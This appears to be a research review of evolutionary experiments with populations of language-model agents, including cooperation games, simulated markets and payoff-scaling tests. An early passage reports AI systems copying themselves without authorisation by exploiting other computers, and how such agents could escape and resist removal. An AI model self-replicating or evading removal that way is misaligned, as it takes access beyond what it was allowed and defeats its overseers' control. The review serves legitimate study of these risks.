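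In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond to a published commentary on their paper. They argue that breeders of complex AI systems have to judge the systems by their behaviour, and so can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports this. A system that fails once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If it then handles a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

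### If agents copy themselves

Both sides agree that selection would become dangerous if AI agents reproduced without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". An agent's fitness would then be the number of its copies that keep running, regardless of what people thought of them. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but note that the ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

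Attempts to remove such agents could make the survivors harder to remove, just as antibiotics can leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks it plausible that some agents will eventually escape. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because he and Friederich cite most computer viruses as an example of copying without mutation, and defenders have had much less practice against programs that vary and pass on their improvements. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolving AI could inherit what an earlier version had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

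Control over copying is a matter of degree, so a regulator needs a way to measure it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the whole system around it. The same model could pass if a company runs a fixed number of copies, but fail if the software around it can start new copies, change their instructions and keep the ones that last longest.

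## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran one of the first evolutionary experiments with language-model agents. Their agents played a donor game, in which a player can give up resources so that another player gains more than the giver loses. Partners change, so a generous player gets something back only if later partners know its record. After each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors.

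Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

Selection may have caused these trends, because strategies that scored well were passed on through the survivors' advice. But the model might also tend to make each new strategy more generous than the last, whatever had succeeded before. Such biased mutation would produce a steady trend even if the survivors were chosen at random. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, report that Vallinder and Hughes recognised this possibility and could not rule it out.

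### A control group without selection

To separate the two causes, Pilgrim and colleagues included a population with mutation and inheritance but no selection. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

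Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, it paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" for a newcomer.

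Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payoff rules. The agents also got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not learn which choices earned higher payoffs.

In the control group there were no payments. Two agents chosen at random left in each round, and newcomers received rewritten prompts from randomly chosen agents. The averages over ten runs of each version were:

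| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy market** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Token market** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Both markets put the original agents under heavy pressure. An agent that was right 37 per cent of the time lost 215 units per round in the accuracy market, where it needed 80 per cent accuracy to break even. In the token market, it could afford only 100 tokens per answer.

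Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the control group, although nothing favoured accurate agents. The rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.117, or 0.039 before). With only ten runs, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the rewriting was unbiased. A model that rewrites a one-line prompt probably tends to make it more elaborate, which leads agents to show more working and make fewer mistakes.

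Selection contributed to the 57-point rise in the accuracy market, where accuracy ended significantly higher than in the control group. But the gap was only 27 points, so selection may not account for the whole rise. The comparison is also imperfect because the control group replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced 0.74 on average, which gave biased rewriting more opportunities in the control group.

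In the token market, selection worked against the bias from rewriting. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent even though rewriting alone seemed to raise it, so the change in accuracy from the first round to the last probably understates the effect of selection.

The token market did not penalise correct answers, but accuracy fell because this model calculates better when it writes out more steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. An analyst could have predicted short answers from the payment rule alone, but would have needed to know how the model does arithmetic, which is a fact about its formative history, to predict wrong ones.

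The researchers also traced each prompt to its founder. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder out of 20, which never happened in the control group. Every token-market run ended with lower accuracy and shorter answers than every accuracy-market run, so the winning founder's identity made little difference to the outcome. A researcher could predict the behaviour without knowing the ancestry, as with Fisher's sex ratio.

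Few real customers would keep paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten, so the token market is a better model of work that nobody checks than of work that customers check. The experiment also covers only one language model and one kind of task.

### Fixed strategies and changing shares

New prompts kept appearing in the simulated markets, but in most other experiments, researchers collect a fixed set of strategies and calculate how their shares of the population would change. In these experiments, a rise in cooperation means that cooperative strategies have become more common, not that any agent has learned to cooperate.

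Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this method to compare GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models came out in 2025 and 2026, and their developers have since released more capable ones. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. It then turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

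The evolving population had 12 agents, all using strategies from the same model. Each agent had an attitude and drew a random program with that attitude for every match. The population evolved through a Moran process without mutation until all 12 agents had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this 500 times for each condition. He copied the design from an earlier study of ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results for old and new models are comparable.

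The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the models received the standard prompt. A "balanced" population starts with four agents of each attitude, and an "aggressive" population starts with eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other attitudes. In runs with errors, each move has a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite.

| | Balanced | Aggressive | Balanced, errors | Aggressive, errors |
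|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 12% | 24% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 24% | 20% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 36% | 31% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 22% | 14% | 52% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older)** | 4% | 36% | 15% | 41% |
| **ChatGPT-4o (older)** | 14% | 66% | 16% | 59% |
| **Chance alone** | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

The last row gives the results expected if payoffs had no effect, so that an attitude's chance of taking over equalled its starting share. Without errors, selection clearly worked against aggression in nearly every case. Zúñiga Bolívar instead emphasises that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. That count is less informative because cooperative and neutral strategies often behave almost identically. Claude's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperate with each other at least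 99 per cent of the time, so which of them wins is almost random.

The effect of the starting mix depended on the strategies' payoffs. Claude's aggressive strategies averaged 1.00 per round against each other, while its cooperative strategies averaged 1.89 against the aggressive ones. The cooperative strategies did better against every kind of opponent, so in a large population they would spread from any starting point. Aggressive strategies still took over in 12 per cent of the runs that started with an aggressive majority, because chance can outweigh selection in a population of 12 agents.

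Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a different game when the prompt disguised the dilemma as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. The average payoffs per round were:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| **Cooperative** | 0.99 | 2.57 |

This is a coordination game. If these were the only two attitudes, cooperative strategies would spread in a large population only if they made up more than about 28 per cent of it. Populations that start with eight aggressive agents are near that threshold, because a third of their members are cooperative or neutral. Aggression took over in 65 per cent of the runs that started this way, almost exactly the share expected from chance alone, and in 24 per cent of the runs that started balanced. Predicting the outcome in this model therefore requires knowing the starting mix as well as the payoffs.

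Errors helped aggressive strategies in every balanced population. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes each earn 3 per round. If each move can flip by accident, they retaliate against each other's mistakes and eventually spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, which lowers their average to 2.25. Cooperative strategies then lose much of their advantage.

With errors and an aggressive majority, aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs across all the prompts. Three of the twelve combinations exceeded the 67 per cent expected by chance, but one of them, at 70 per cent, was within sampling error.

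### Labels and outcomes

The label "aggressive" describes the instruction that the model received, so a population taken over by aggressive agents might still cooperate most of the time. Zúñiga Bolívar also had the models criticise and rewrite their own strategies before the tournament. Among Claude's strategies, this raised the rate of aggressive takeovers from 12 to 59 per cent in populations that started with an aggressive majority. But the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 per round against each other, compared with 1.00 before. They had become less destructive, which partly explains why they took over more often.

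The choice of measure also affects the comparison between old and new models. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that Claude may have become more robust to errors, because errors reduced the share of cooperative takeovers by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But errors increased aggressive takeovers by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither comparison is conclusive, since the earlier study probably used only 100 runs per condition.

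Repeating the simulation 500 times also does not reduce a larger source of uncertainty, which is that each model wrote only one set of 75 strategies and another set might have behaved differently. Each model also programmed its own strategies, so differences between models may partly reflect programming skill. The two Google models sometimes differed more from each other than from other companies' models, so it is hard to attribute the results to a company's approach to training.

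### Larger groups

In a two-player game, an agent that retaliates hurts only the partner that exploited it. Willis and colleagues studied games in which agents can't single out an offender. Their agents play in groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds and see only how many others cooperated in previous rounds.

In the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the group. A contributor gets back 0.5 of their own unit in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Everyone would earn 2 if all contributed and 1 if nobody did.

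In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes 1 unit each. A contribution therefore benefits the player who makes it only if the group would otherwise fall one contribution short. A group of 4 needs only 2 contributors, but a group of 64 needs 32, so one player's contribution will rarely decide the outcome in the larger group.

In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows, such as fish. If all show restraint, each earns 2 per round, or 40 over the 20 rounds. If all harvest intensively in the first round, each earns 4 and nothing is left for later rounds.

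This experiment has the same 512 users as the previous section, with the same Collective or Selfish attitudes and the same rule for copying successful peers. In the later of the paper's two versions, users choose between Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Random switches, at a rate of 0.25 per cent, serve as mutation. The results below come from a test in which each agent played 16 games per generation; the researchers found little difference when agents played four.

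| Game | Group size | Collective users | Most common choice | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | Claude Selfish and Gemini Selfish, 26% each | 63% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 19% | Claude Selfish, 37% | 57% |
| Common pool | 4 | 54% | Gemini Collective and Gemini Selfish, 42% each | 90% |
| Public goods | 64 | 10% | GPT Selfish, 66% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | GPT Selfish, 79% | 23% |
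| Common pool | 64 | 20% | Claude Selfish, 36% | 14% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible result) to 100 per cent (the best). The 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24 per cent the group would score if nobody contributed. A group with no contributions scores above 0 because the worst result occurs when just under half the group contributes and gets nothing for it.

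Random switching between the six choices would leave about half the users with a Collective attitude, so shares of 9 or 10 per cent are good evidence of selection if the switches were unbiased. Stronger selection generally reduced the Collective share further. But in the small-group common-pool game, stronger selection increased welfare because it favoured Gemini's strategies, which protected the resource fairly well even when they were selfish.

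The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used a harsher rule. The 64 highest-scoring users kept their choices, and everyone else copied other users in proportion to their payoffs. A tenth of those who copied then mutated. That version had six models and called the selfish attitude Exploitative. In groups of 64, an Exploitative choice was the most common at the end of every run in all three games. In groups of 4, Collective choices were the most common in all 100 runs of the common-pool game, while Exploitative ones were the most common in the other two games.

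Group size therefore mattered under both selection rules. Willis and colleagues suggest that the common-pool game favours Collective users in small groups because some of these groups are, by chance, entirely Collective. If half the population is Collective, a Collective user in a group of 4 has a one in eight chance that the other three members are also Collective. All-Collective groups preserve the resource and earn far more than the rest, so other users copy them. In a group of 64, the chance of having only Collective partners is practically zero.

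### Whether newer models cooperate less

The 2026 studies appear to disagree about the effect of newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the cooperative bias of older models persisted in their successors. In the February version of their paper, Willis and colleagues reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for society when agents put individual gain first. Zúñiga Bolívar noted the tension and left open whether population size or selection method might explain it.

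The game itself probably matters more than either, and the results for GPT-5.4 Mini are the best evidence. It was the most cooperative of the four models in the two-player experiment, but its selfish strategies came to dominate two of the three games in groups of 64. A difference between model generations can't explain why the same model's results changed so much.

The aggressive strategies in the two-player game cooperated in less than 3 per cent of rounds, whoever they played. Cooperative partners soon stopped cooperating with them, so the aggressive strategies earned about 1.08 per round, while cooperative strategies earned 3 with each other. In a large anonymous group, retaliation lowers everyone's payoff and a constant defector keeps its advantage, so refusing to cooperate can succeed there even when it fails in pairs.

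The studies also measured different things. Zúñiga Bolívar recorded which attitude took over. Willis and colleagues' comparison of old and new models measured the total payoff of groups whose members all used the same model. It involved no selection, so it showed how the models followed instructions but not how they would evolve.

Some of the weaker models did well in that comparison because they largely did not follow the instruction to exploit others. In the public goods game, Mistral 7B's Exploitative and Collective strategies differed by only 0.1 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B also failed to program some of their strategies, and the researchers kept only the working ones, which probably favoured simple strategies. Neither is a reasoning model, so the comparison did not separate the effect of a model's age from the effects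 of its ability and type. The later version of the paper omits this comparison and compares only current models.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, offer better evidence for a narrower claim. They tested GPT-4o, from May 2024, and five models or settings from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All had instructions to maximise their own points. In four social dilemmas played once, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three games and about a fifth of the time in the fourth, the public goods game.

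When the researchers changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile, however, GPT-4o usually earned less than any of the newer models. Newer models therefore seem less willing to cooperate when it doesn't benefit them but better at finding cooperation that does, so whether they help or harm a population depends on the rules of the game.

### When the mix of opponents changes

Tewolde and colleagues tried several changes to the rules:

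- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- With a mediator, players can hand over their move to a third party whose instructions everyone can read.
- With contracts, players can agree to pay one another depending on what they do.
- With a reputation system, players change partners and see each new partner's past moves.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Every possible combination of models played each game three times.

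For all the rules except reputation, the researchers then ran the replicator equation on the average payoffs for 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of the six models. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
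| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

There was no mutation, and no agent changed its behaviour during the evolutionary calculation. Payoffs rose under the added rules because models that cooperated poorly lost their share of the population. In the original games, selection instead removed the models that cooperated.

A model's success also depended on which others remained. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, and the second-lowest after selection. Averaged over all four games with contracts, it started ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.78 against 0.56, and finished behind it, at 0.71 against 0.80. The uncertainty around these averages is large, but the researchers plausibly suggest that Claude was sometimes too generous to models that occasionally defected, and that this lowered its payoff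 less as those models became rare.

A customer who chose Qwen3-30B for its average score might therefore get worse results than expected once other customers had switched models. Equilibrium analysis avoids this mistake by evaluating a strategy against the opponents it will eventually face. But the eventual population depends on which models were present at the start and in what shares.

The researchers report results only for populations that began with equal shares. They also prove that each of their rules allows both a cooperative equilibrium and one in which everyone defects. A population with many unconditional defectors might therefore stay at universal defection. The high payoffs in the table resulted from selection among these six models from an even start, and don't show that every population would learn to cooperate.

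Reputation worked less well, with average payoffs of 0.32 when agents saw only their partner's past moves and 0.23 when they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. The researchers could not calculate the effects of selection with reputation, because an agent's payoff depends on every agent it has met and cannot be worked out from a table of payoffs for each pair.

### Agents that rewrite their programs

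The agents in the open-source games of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner adapted by rewriting their programs over ten matches. All of them ran on Kimi-K2, a model from 2025, and were prompted to be payoff-maximising, honest or deceptive. A language model used as a judge classified only about 10 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

The agents' programs became simpler in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, but more complex in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid, score 1 for collecting a coin of their own colour and lose 2 when the other player takes it.

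Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then averaged the payoffs for each pair of instructions and used the replicator equation to calculate how the three types would spread. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting mix, eliminating the honest and deceptive types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. An analyst could predict the winner from the payoffs alone in the Coin Game, but would also need the starting shares in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

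The replicator calculation behind these predictions holds the average payoffs fixed while the shares of each type change, but those averages came from agents that were still revising their programs. If honest agents learned to deal with deceptive ones after more than ten matches, the payoffs would change, and the stable states might too. The experiment shows how agents adapt to one opponent and how fixed types would spread, but it does not combine the two.

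### The same game in different units

All these calculations begin with a payoff table and a record of the models' choices when shown it. In game theory, multiplying every payoff by ten does not change a player's best choice or the equilibria. Under the replicator equation, the population follows the same path ten times faster. A researcher might therefore expect an agent to make the same choices whether the payoffs are in dollars or cents.

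Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this expectation with 10,000 games played by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20. Each model played only against itself, in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties as payoffs. At the basic scale, each player received a penalty of 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. In each game, the researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and gave the instructions in one of five languages.

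The scale of the penalties substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also varied with the language. Each agent was told to be either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told to be selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if told to be cooperative.

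This reversal may reflect confusion about small penalties, since the researchers did not establish that the models understood the dilemma. Some of the variation between languages may also come from the wording, because the Arabic and Chinese instructions described the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward.

This experiment involved no selection or mutation, and each model played only against copies of itself. The differences must therefore come from the models' training and the prompts. They matter for the evolutionary studies because each study measured its strategies using particular payoff values. If a model cooperates at one payoff scale and defects at another, changing the units could change which model spreads, even though the game is the same. To forecast a market of such agents, an analyst has to observe them at the stakes and in the language they will encounter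 there.
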